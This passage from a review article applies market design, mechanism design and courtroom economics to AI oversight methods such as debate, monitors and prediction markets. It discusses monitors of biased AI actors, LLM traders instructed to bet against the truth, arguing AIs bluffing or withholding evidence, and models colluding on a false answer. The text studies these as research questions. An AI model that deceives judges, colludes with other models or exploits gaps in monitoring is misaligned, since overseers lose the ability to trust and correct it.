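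This protection makes the result much less decisive. Suppose one trader has a tenth of all the questions, and the designer wants to ensure that withholding them changes each model's chance of winning by at most 2.5 percentage points. Under the theorem's bound, a model that answered every question correctly would beat one that got every one wrong only 62% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the draw and compare the scores directly, as long as the traders have submitted all their evidence.

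Somebody also has to check the evidence. Hossain and colleagues have a language model do this and let traders challenge its decisions by staking points, which they lose if the decision doesn't change. They argue that a trader who knows the model is wrong can expect to profit from a challenge, but that depends on how much effort it takes to make the case. If a successful challenge earns 5 points, a failed one loses 20 and writing it takes 2 points' worth of effort, a trader needs to be more than 88% sure of winning to expect a profit, so many mistakes would go unchallenged.

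Payments can also produce redundant evidence. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets on whether datasets would be released by a deadline. A monitor looked for news about each dataset, and a reviewer later decided how each market should settle. When the monitor was paid by the number of reports, it also passed along reports that repeated earlier ones. These took up the reviewer's time, and an average of 2.22 of up to 60 markets settled incorrectly. When the monitor was paid only for new, independent evidence, the average was 0.80.

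Chen, Peng and colleagues say this result is "largely by construction", because they chose how profitable the repeats were and how much time the repeats wasted. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real market. The researchers also had two Claude models read generated news reports with and without the repeats. The repeats barely changed the accuracy of either model's forecasts, although the researchers had assumed in the simulation that weaker readers would count them as new evidence. If current models are this hard to mislead with repetition, the wasted review time is the more realistic concern.

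The simulation also shows that evidence has little value if traders can't profit from it. Perfect monitoring raised the market's overall score by only 0.09 when it was the first improvement, but by 0.33 when it came after improvements to the market's other parts, including the trading subsidy.

### When rewards are free

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives a much more optimistic result about weak monitors. In its example, a strong AI, the actor, sees a number θ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and then chooses an action. The human's ideal action is θ, but the actor's is θ + b, where b is the actor's bias. A weaker AI, the monitor, can't see θ but can see b, perhaps by reading the actor's reasoning. The monitor's ideal action is θ + w, where w is its own bias. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the chosen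 action and that party's ideal action.

Bergemann and colleagues compare three powers that the human could give the monitor. It could approve the actor or replace its action with a fixed value of 1/2, limit which actions the actor may take, or set the actor's rewards. If the monitor's bias is 0.1, the human's average losses are:

| Monitor's power | Actor has no bias | Actor has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
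| Approve or replace | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the rewards can correct the actor completely, but it corrects toward its own preference. This helps the human when the actor is badly biased and hurts when the actor already serves the human well. A monitor that can only approve the actor or replace it with a fixed action wrongly approves an actor with a bias of 0.3, even though the fixed action would give the human a slightly lower loss of 0.083.

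The human can do better by restricting the monitor to a prepared menu of rewards. The monitor reports the actor's bias, and the menu supplies rewards that cancel the reported bias. If the report is true, the actor chooses θ, the human's ideal. The monitor would prefer to understate the bias by 0.1, so that the actor ends up at θ + 0.1. To prevent this, the menu also offers the actor a bonus for either of two extreme actions far outside the normal range, such as 1.8 and −0.8. The bonuses are just large enough that the actor takes an extreme action only if the report was false, and then only for some values of θ.

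For example, suppose the actor's bias is 0.3 and the monitor reports 0.2. The actor chooses θ + 0.1 when θ is below 0.9, which is what the monitor wants, but chooses 1.8 when θ is higher. The monitor's average loss is 0.056, compared with 0.010 if it tells the truth. Bergemann and colleagues prove that with sufficiently extreme actions, honesty is the monitor's only best choice, and the human gets the ideal outcome for every value of θ (apart from ties at exactly 0 and 1). The human doesn't need to know the monitor's bias, only a limit on its size.

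The result assumes that rewards cost the human nothing and can be as large as necessary, including infinite penalties for actions that aren't on the menu, and that the actor responds perfectly to them. The extreme actions must be possible, and the human must be willing to let the actor take them. The monitor must also know the actor's bias exactly, without any effort to learn it.

Free rewards are plausible in training, where a developer can change them at will. Assuming exact knowledge of the bias is harder to defend. If an honest monitor underestimates the bias by 0.05, the actor takes the extreme action 5% of the time, and the human's average loss is 0.036. Without the extreme actions, the average loss from the same mistake would be 0.0025.

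The assumption that monitoring is free matters even more, because without it the auditor's problem returns. Suppose the actor usually has no bias but occasionally has a bias of 0.3, and checking adds 0.01 to the monitor's loss. A monitor that doesn't check can report no bias, but this raises its loss by 0.237 when the actor is biased. Checking therefore reduces its expected loss only if the actor is biased more than about 4% of the time. Below that, the monitor stops checking and the remaining bias goes uncorrected.

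More extreme actions would give the monitor a stronger reason to look. Moving the upper action from 1.8 to 3, and the lower one to match, would reduce the threshold to below 1%. But the human would then lose 0.21, rather than 0.036, from an honest error of 0.05 in measuring the bias.

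## When some traders know more than others

A market's price may not reflect information even when that information costs nothing to find. The traders who have it may be unable to get anyone to trade with them, or may earn more by holding it back.

### Why informed traders may find no partner

Anyone who offers you a bet probably has a reason to expect to win it. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, formalize this observation as the no-trade theorem. It concerns traders who dislike risk, have already made every trade that benefits them all, such as buying insurance, and then receive private news. They agree on what each piece of news would mean. It is also common knowledge that they all find a proposed trade acceptable, meaning that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, they won't trade, however different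 their news is.

In one example, two traders, Alice and Bob, consider a bet on a yes-or-no question. Bob would pay Alice $1 if the answer is "yes", and she would pay him $1 if it is "no". The signal has five possible values, and each trader sees only part of it.

| Signal | Probability with "yes" | Probability with "no" | Alice sees | Bob sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
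| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Alice thinks "yes" has a two-thirds chance and Bob thinks "no" does, so both want to bet. But Bob would refuse if he saw signal 1, since "yes" would then be 80% likely. So if Alice sees "1 or 2" and Bob accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse when he sees "4 or 5". So if Alice sees "3 or 4" and Bob accepts, she can infer that the signal is 3 and her chance of winning is only 50%. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she will refuse.

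Milgrom and Stokey also show that prices can change to reflect everyone's news without any trade. But then nobody profits from having the news, which brings back Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox.

Informed traders therefore need a partner who is willing to lose on average. This could be someone who trades for another reason, such as needing cash, or a sponsor who pays for good forecasts. In AI training, the developer acts as the sponsor by supplying the rewards, and the AIs can't refuse to take part.

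### How a dealer sets prices

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, study a dealer who trades with anyone but can't tell who is informed. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. A share μ of the traders know its value, and the rest buy or sell at random. The dealer loses money when an informed trader buys and makes it back, on average, when an uninformed one does. If competition forces the dealer to break even, the selling price (the ask) must satisfy:

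½μ(1 − ask) = ½(1 − μ)(ask − ½)

This gives an ask of (1 + μ)/2. By the same reasoning, the dealer's buying price (the bid) is (1 − μ)/2.

If 20% of traders are informed, the dealer sells at 0.60 and buys at 0.40. The ask is also the probability that the asset is worth 1, given that someone has just bought it. After each trade, the dealer updates this probability and sets new prices.

| Share of informed traders | First ask | First bid | Average number of trades until the dealer is 95% sure of the true value |
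|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 150 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 6 |

When a larger share μ of traders is informed, trading is more expensive for everyone else, but the price approaches the true value in fewer trades. As μ nears 1, the ask nears 1 and the bid nears 0, so informed traders have almost nothing to gain.

In this version, the market never closes completely because uninformed traders accept any price, but it can close if they are free to refuse. Suppose each of them values the asset at a random amount between zero and twice its expected value, and trades only at a price better than that amount. The first ask is then 1/(2(1 − μ)), which reaches 1 when half the traders are informed. No uninformed trader will pay that much, so trade stops. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, all purchases stopped when only 30% of traders were informed.

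A closed market stays closed until the traders' private information comes out some other way, because the dealer learns only from trades. Glosten and Milgrom point out that everyone could be better off if the dealer accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on others. Similarly, a judge who rejects every argument that might hide a flaw learns nothing from the sound ones.

### Releasing information gradually

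An informed trader who can trade more than once also has to decide how much to reveal each time. In the model of Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, one insider knows an asset's value v, while dealers know only that it is normally distributed around p₀. The dealers see the total of all orders but can't separate the insider's order from the random orders of uninformed traders. In equilibrium:

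insider's order = β(v − p₀), where β = σ_v⁻¹σ_u

price = p₀ + λ × total orders, where λ = σ_v/(2σ_u)

Here σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders.

Suppose p₀ is $50, σ_v is $10 and σ_u is 100 shares. An insider who knows the asset is worth $60 buys 100 shares. This raises the price to $55 on average, for a profit of $500. Buying 200 shares would raise the price to $60 and leave no profit.

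After one round of trading, half the dealers' uncertainty remains, measured as variance. Doubling σ_u, the standard deviation of uninformed trading, doubles the insider's trades and profit but doesn't change how much uncertainty remains. Kyle notes that it would if the insider disliked risk.

With many rounds, the insider reveals the information gradually, since a large early order would make later ones less profitable. If trading is continuous, the uncertainty falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at the end of the day. In the example, the insider's expected profit doubles to $1,000. Stopping halfway through the day would leave half the uncertainty, as a single round does.

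Kyle's insider resembles the expert who sells information in tiny pieces. Hubinger requires the arguing AI to be myopic to prevent this behavior. But Kyle's insider needs uninformed traders to hide among. Under Hanson's scoring rule, which pays for each improvement in the forecast, a lone informed trader can collect the whole payment in one step. Timing matters when several traders each know something different.

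### When to speak and when to wait

Chen and Waggoner (2017) show in *Informational Substitutes* that the best timing depends on whether the pieces of information are substitutes or complements. Two pieces are substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other, and complements if each is worth more. For example, a barometer reading and the sight of clouds are substitutes, because the reading is less useful for predicting rain once you have seen the clouds. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither is much use alone for predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

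Suppose Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. On their last turns, both report honestly because they have nothing left to gain by hiding what they know. The final forecast therefore reflects everything they know. This fixes their total expected profit, so Alice does best by making Bob's expected profit as small as possible.

The two cases below use a scoring-rule market with b = 100. In the first, a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and Alice and Bob have each run a separate test that is right 80% of the time. In the second, a conclusion is true only if two premises are both true. Each premise independently has a 50% chance of being true, so the market starts at 25%. Alice knows whether the first premise is true, and Bob knows whether the second is.

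| | Alice's expected profit if she speaks at once | If she waits |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same claim | 19.3 | 12.6 |
| Two premises, both needed | 21.6 | 34.7 |

Because the tests are substitutes, Alice should report her result before Bob's makes it less valuable. With the premises, which are complements, she should let Bob report his first and then supply the other one.

Chen and Waggoner prove that this pattern is general. If the traders' pieces of information are all substitutes, in a strong sense that also covers partial disclosures, traders rush to reveal what they know in every equilibrium. If they are complements, traders all wait as long as they can. The results assume that traders can work out one another's information from the forecasts. Chen and Waggoner also looked for scoring rules that would turn any given information into substitutes, and found that this is impossible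 in general.

Traders can also bluff. Suppose Alice knows that her premise is false, Bob believes whatever her forecast implies, and forecasts must stay between 1% and 99%. Alice raises the forecast from 25% to 50%, as if her premise were true, and loses 41 points. Half the time, Bob's premise is true and he raises the forecast to 99%. Alice then lowers it to 1% and earns 460 points. She earns 189 points on average by bluffing, compared with 28 for an honest report at the start. Bob would learn to distrust her, so they can't settle into a routine in which she reports honestly and he believes her.

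Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, trace the difference to how the traders' signals are related. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the signals are independent once the true answer is fixed, like the two tests. It generally isn't if the signals are independent to begin with and together determine the answer, like the two premises. In that case, no equilibrium is certain to settle the question in a finite number of rounds.

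A sponsor can discourage waiting by paying less for later improvements. In the example with two premises, a trader does better by speaking at once than by staying silent if payments fall by more than about 21% per turn. But smaller payments also give later traders less reason to correct mistakes.

### Premises that persuade only in combination

Traders may eventually reveal everything even if they bluff and delay. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, studies markets with infinitely many rounds packed into a fixed period. He calls an asset separable if the traders can never all share the same estimate of its value when pooling their information would improve that estimate. For separable assets, the price in every equilibrium approaches what the traders would believe if they pooled their information. For other assets, some starting beliefs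 allow an equilibrium in which the price never approaches that pooled estimate.

Suppose Alice sees one fair coin and Bob sees another, and the question is whether the coins match. Whatever Alice sees, she thinks the chance of a match is 50%, and so does Bob. Neither can profit by changing the forecast, so it can stay at 50% forever, although together they know the answer.

The total of 1,024 invoices is separable, even if each trader has seen only some of them, because each trader's information adds to the total. A conclusion that needs every premise to be true is also separable, because only one combination of premises makes it true. The traders may wait, but with enough rounds the price approaches the truth. Ostrovsky also finds that in a market with finitely many rounds, the error shrinks as the number of rounds grows, although the proof needs an extra condition when there are several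 informed traders.

Later work found that this guarantee is fragile. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that a small change in what traders know can make a separable asset non-separable, and propose fixing this by letting traders acquire more signals. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that markets can fail to combine traders' information even for separable assets when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike unknown odds. The opening price, set by an uninformed market maker, can then affect how much information the market reveals. Their prediction market experiment supported both conclusions.

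AIs that write arguments have an advantage over traders who can only change a price. Alice can say that her coin landed heads, and Bob can then work out whether the coins match. But if she is paid only for changing the forecast, and nobody expects Bob to follow up, she earns nothing for saying so.

In market making, one AI usually knows both premises and can put them in a single argument. The difficulty returns if each argument has room for only one. Suppose the conclusion is true, but the judge gives it a 50% chance until every necessary premise has appeared. Under the same assumptions as the earlier coin example, where the arguing AI sometimes stays silent, the forecaster's first prediction would be:

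| Turns available | One premise needed | Two premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

A true answer that depends on several premises needs more turns than one that depends on a single fact. Longer arguments would help if the judge can follow them, but not when each AI knows only some of the premises, since each may still prefer to wait for the other.

### Traders who make the same mistakes

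Several traders are useful only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If N traders are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, together they are worth about this many independent traders:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten traders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent traders. Adding more traders never raises that number to 2, because it stays below 1/r, where r is the correlation.

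*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation in a market of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The traders chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. Each started with $100 and kept its winnings from one question to the next. Over three rounds per question, each trader saw the current price, gave an answer with a confidence level, and bet if its confidence was higher than the price.

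The traders' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten traders were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. This difference is within the margin of error, but the market brought no large gain. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of traders rose from 5 to 40.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training step that makes a model favour the kinds of answers raters prefer. In Tulu 3, an open-weight model family with published versions from before and after this step, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a developer may not want to skip the step. Using models from different families lowered the correlation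 to about 0.40, at which ten traders count as about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

The researchers also told some traders to work out the truth and bet against it. They compared the market with a group debate, in which the models read one another's answers before answering again. (This is not the two-sided game before a judge.)

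| Honest and hostile models | Market accuracy | Group debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Discussion did better than the market when at least half the models were honest, but the market did better when most were hostile. The scoring rule makes it expensive to push a price far in one direction, which may limit the damage. But the traders followed a fixed betting rule and didn't plan ahead, so the experiment doesn't test whether language models would delay or bluff. The traders were also overconfident, and questions about popular misconceptions may be especially likely to produce shared errors. The formula comes from survey sampling, and Begin and colleagues use it as an approximation, not as a result about market prices.

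The finding conflicts with an assumption in the theory of prover-estimator debate, that both debaters have the same heuristics, as copies of one model would. Copies are also likely to miss the same flaws. Similarly, if a forecaster and an arguing AI shared a false belief, neither would identify a reason to change the forecast.

### When traders can change the verdict

Only part of market theory carries over to AI oversight. Developers can subsidize the game, so the no-trade theorem isn't an obstacle. The reasons for waiting carry over if the judge's verdict, once all the information is out, doesn't depend on who presented it or in what order. But in the models above, trading can't change the asset's value. Kyle's insider can move the price but not the value v, so anyone who knows v can profit by correcting a wrong price.

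Manipulation can make a market more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds to Kyle's model a trader who wants to push the price toward a target that the other traders don't know. When they are more uncertain about the target, informed traders can earn more by trading against the manipulator, which gives them more reason to seek information.

A judge's verdict gives no such protection, because an AI that misleads the judge also changes the outcome that settles the forecast. The proof that traders are honest on their last turn fails too, because the last AI to speak may do better by changing the judge's mind than by reporting its own belief.

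*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) studies this problem with two traders, Alice and Bob, whose votes help determine the outcome. If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice predicts his vote and the price reflects the expected outcome. If he is likely enough to trade, she chooses a price that lets them split the profit at the sponsor's expense. In one example, Alice colludes once Bob's chance of trading reaches about 5%.

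Hossain and colleagues point out a related difficulty with markets that settle on submitted evidence. A trader in such a market doesn't have a single belief about the result, because the result depends on which evidence the trader submits. They also describe a design by Srinivasan and colleagues that is closer to market making. The market ends at random after one of the reports and pays earlier traders according to how well they predicted the last report. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of that market, even though nobody observes the true answer. But Hossain and colleagues prefer to settle on evidence that outsiders can inspect, because otherwise the traders' beliefs are tested only against other beliefs.

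Random audits like those in the solver-auditor game can restore some of the market's protection if an independent result, such as a program's results on hidden tests, replaces the judge's verdict on the audited questions. Such audits can't cover questions that nobody can settle independently, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for.

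## Experiments with judges who know less than the debaters

In a lawsuit, the people who know most about the facts usually want a particular verdict. Economists have studied when a judge can still learn the truth from them, and their main result applies closely to AI debate.

As Botelho (2001) recounts in *Strategic behavior at trial*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found in 1986 that if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a naive judge reaches the decision that full information would support. The judge must be able to verify what each side presents, but doesn't have to think about why they present it.

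Suppose a landlord and a tenant dispute the cost of some repairs, and both have copies of every receipt and refund. The true cost is $5,000. If the judge leans toward $6,000, the tenant can produce a refund that the landlord left out, and if the judge leans toward $4,000, the landlord can produce a missing receipt. Both sides run out of useful evidence only when the judge's estimate reaches $5,000.

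*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) gives a modern version of the argument for a choice between two actions, where each side can prove the exact facts at no cost. If an equilibrium sometimes led to the wrong action, the side that preferred the right one could do better by revealing the proof. This rules out every bad equilibrium, the standard that Brown-Cohen and colleagues set for debate.

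Debate fails when each side has only its own evidence. In an example from *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), two advocates have separate pools of true observations. A fifth of the observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the average is 5. The advocate who wants a high figure shows only 9s, and the second advocate shows only 4s. If the judge sees equal numbers of both, their average is 6.5. If the second advocate had the full record, they could show it and bring the figure down to 5.

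The judge can also fix this by giving the advocates equal numbers of opportunities to speak instead of equal numbers of observations on display. The low advocate then has something useful to show four times as often, and the upward and downward pressures balance at 5:

0.2 × (9 − 5) = 0.8 × (5 − 4)

Rivals may also choose what evidence to create, as lobbyists do when they commission studies. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that rivals with exactly opposed preferences usually reveal everything in every equilibrium. Either one can guarantee itself the payoff from full disclosure by commissioning a conclusive study, and because one's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than that. But if both can choose only from a very limited set of studies, competition can leave the judge with less information. A debater who knows that an argument is wrong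 but can't find the flaw has a similar problem, because they can't produce the conclusive evidence.

### When evidence is costly or false

Competition can also backfire when presenting evidence takes effort. Suppose an advocate has evidence that would raise the judge's belief in a claim from 50% to 60%, and presenting it is worth the effort only for a gain of more than 8 percentage points. A lone advocate will present it. But if the advocate expects a second party's evidence to raise the judge's belief to 55% anyway, presenting the evidence gains only 5 points, so the advocate stays silent.

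Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that adding a second party can leave the judge worse off for this reason, even if that party wants the opposite verdict. The effect reverses when the penalty falls on hiding evidence instead, for example because an auditor might discover it. Each side then discloses more when the other does. In AI debate, this favors penalizing a debater for what it leaves out rather than for what it says.

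Whether claims can be verified matters as much as the penalty for lying. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that an arbitrator does strictly better by hearing two opposed parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator would on average be as well informed as they are. Shin suspected that this result depended on the parties being unable to lie. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, confirmed this with a model in which two equally informed rivals can misreport the facts, but face a penalty that rises with the size of the lie.

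In Vaccari's model, some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. Some equilibria always reveal the truth, but they depend on the judge holding implausible beliefs. In more plausible equilibria, the judge learns the truth only some of the time, and an independent investigation can work better than an adversarial hearing. Both sides are reliably honest only when the facts are so one-sided that a lie big enough to change the decision would do the liar more harm than good.

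The main deterrent to lying for an AI debater is the risk that its opponent will expose the lie. That risk depends on whether the judge can tell that the opponent is right. Experiments test this with judges who cannot see the evidence, are less skilled than the debaters, or are already convinced of the wrong answer.

### When only the debaters can read the text

The first large experiments gave judges questions about a text that only the debaters could read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two language models read the story and argued for different answers over several rounds. The judge, a person or a weaker model, saw only their arguments.

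These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human ratings, where the rater hears only from the AI that wrote the answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues summarize the earlier results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one- or two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard questions of this kind. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues then found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges in every version they tried.

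These experiments nearly meet Milgrom and Roberts's conditions. Both debaters have the whole text, and either can point to the passage that settles the question. But the benefit of debate may come mostly from finding that passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. A person overseeing an AI will often have all the relevant material and still be unable to tell whether the AI's reasoning about it is right.

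Consultancy can also be a weak baseline for debate. Many experiments assign the consultant an answer that is wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it is right 74% of the time, that judge scores 74%. Part of debate's lead over assigned consultancy may therefore come from making the consultant defend answers it would not have chosen.

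### When the judge is less skilled

In *Adversarial Decision Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) study a court that must choose between two interested parties' explanations of evidence that everyone can see. The court's decisions are biased toward the party with the less likely and more extreme explanation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at telling which explanation fits the evidence, or as the amount of evidence grows.

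In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with weak AI models judging strong ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's gains over consultancy in these tests were smaller than in the hidden-text experiments. Carro and colleagues report that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

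Elasky and colleagues studied what separates the successes from the failures. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution. Both argued their positions for two rounds. A weaker model, which saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

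The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages separate scores for how well it identifies correct and incorrect answers. A judge that approved every solution from a proposer who was right 74% of the time would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 43%, because it would never identify a wrong answer.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater's accuracy alone | Judge's accuracy alone | Gain from debate, in points |
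|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. The first depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions, and simpler instructions reduced the gain to 7.3 points. Adding a second consultant to match the critic's computation didn't close the gap on the coding problems, so the first pair's gain doesn't seem to come just from using more computation.

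Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct answers as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the AI to produce more like it.

The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge doesn't explain which pairs benefited. On the coding problems, debate worked with a gap of 8.5 points but failed with gaps of 8.7 and 13.2. It also isn't enough for a debater to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since every debater was. Elasky and colleagues found that two other conditions held in all three successful pairs and failed in the other two.

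The critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was after seeing the answer alone. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic and judge had almost identical scores, so the critic had nothing to add. The judge also had to check the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. When the researchers reviewed cases that the judge had decided correctly, they found that judges in the successful pairs had almost always worked through the problem themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases when it heard only from the proposer, but in 16% to 31% when a critic took part.

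Five pairs can't show which condition matters more, because both conditions failed together. The three successful pairs were also the most capable overall. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and suggest that developers test both conditions on their own tasks before relying on debate.

The benefit was also limited. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so debate passed on the critic's assessment without clearly improving on it. A developer who already trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. This critic was also free to say what it believed, whereas an oversight method must work even when the critic has a reason to mislead.

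### Debates without rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a version in which the judge saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening position. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in the successful pairs the verdicts matched 94% to 99% of the time. A developer who needs only a verdict could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the further rounds.

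This is consistent with the theory of long debates. In the invoice debate, each round narrows the dispute until the judge can check what remains. The critic in this experiment could go straight to an input that made a program fail, so there was nothing to narrow, but an obfuscated argument offers no such shortcut. Rebuttals may also matter more when debate supplies the training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker.

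### Letting the experts settle it themselves

A judge who can't follow the arguments may do better to let the experts reach agreement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), using 620 hard multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, that two strong models had answered differently. In the debate version, each model had to defend its original answer. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the specific point they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer after each turn. Both versions lasted up to five turns, and a much weaker model then gave the final answer.

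| What the judge used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

The researchers kept only questions on which exactly one of the two original answers was correct, so choosing between them at random would be right half the time. These judges were right no more often than that after the debates.

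This experiment selects different questions from the one by Elasky and colleagues, which matters when comparing them, even though its results look worse for debate. When a critic is free to agree, the judge learns something from its agreement before it has made any argument. Jiang and colleagues kept only disagreements, so their judges had to work out who was right from the arguments alone. This test is harder and closer to what debate is supposed to make possible.

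The collaborative version mostly removes the judge's role. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. If q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two competing answers, the accuracies are roughly:

debate: q

collaboration: P(models agree on the right answer) + q × P(models still disagree)

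A judge with no relevant skill has a q of one half, so collaboration does better than debate if the models usually agree on the truth. As q rises, the gap narrows. Jiang and colleagues observed this pattern when they varied the judge for one pair of models. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger groups.

Agreement between models can also mislead judges. On the hardest questions, judges reached 57% to 58% accuracy with separate advice from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but only 38% to 39% after the two models had talked to each other. Claude alone was right 64% of the time, so it must often have given up a correct answer. Across all the questions, a judge who always sided with the generally better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more than with collaboration.

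Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow their instructions and try to find the truth. Their method can help a weak judge use honest models, but it doesn't give dishonest ones a reason to be honest. If both models shared a goal that conflicted with the judge's, they could agree on a false answer.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Experiments with two or three judges show little about how quickly oversight fails as AI systems improve. Engels and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* by treating oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They rated players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent.

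They studied four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. In what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate under this arrangement for a given Elo gap. But success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

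Smaller steps make each stage easier, but a longer chain has more places to fail. If each stage independently succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of four succeeds 66% of the time. Smaller steps therefore help only if the reliability of each stage rises enough to make up for the extra stages. Debate's ranking applies only to these four games and the models that played them.

### When the judge already believes the wrong answer

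A judge may have the evidence and enough skill to assess it, but start the debate with a false belief. Legal economists disagree about whether competing lawyers can correct such a belief. Botelho describes a 1996 model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which a jury estimates how often a coin lands heads, while each side pays for flips and reports only the favorable ones. The jury is naive and biased, but it still reaches the right estimate in their numerical examples.

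In 2000, Farmer and Pecorino showed that this depends on the kind of bias. Froeb and Kobayashi's jury acts as if it had already seen some extra flips, which matter less as real evidence accumulates. If the jury instead multiplies every estimate by a fixed factor, such as 1.2, more evidence doesn't help. Farmer and Pecorino found that competition doesn't remove this kind of bias and can make it worse.

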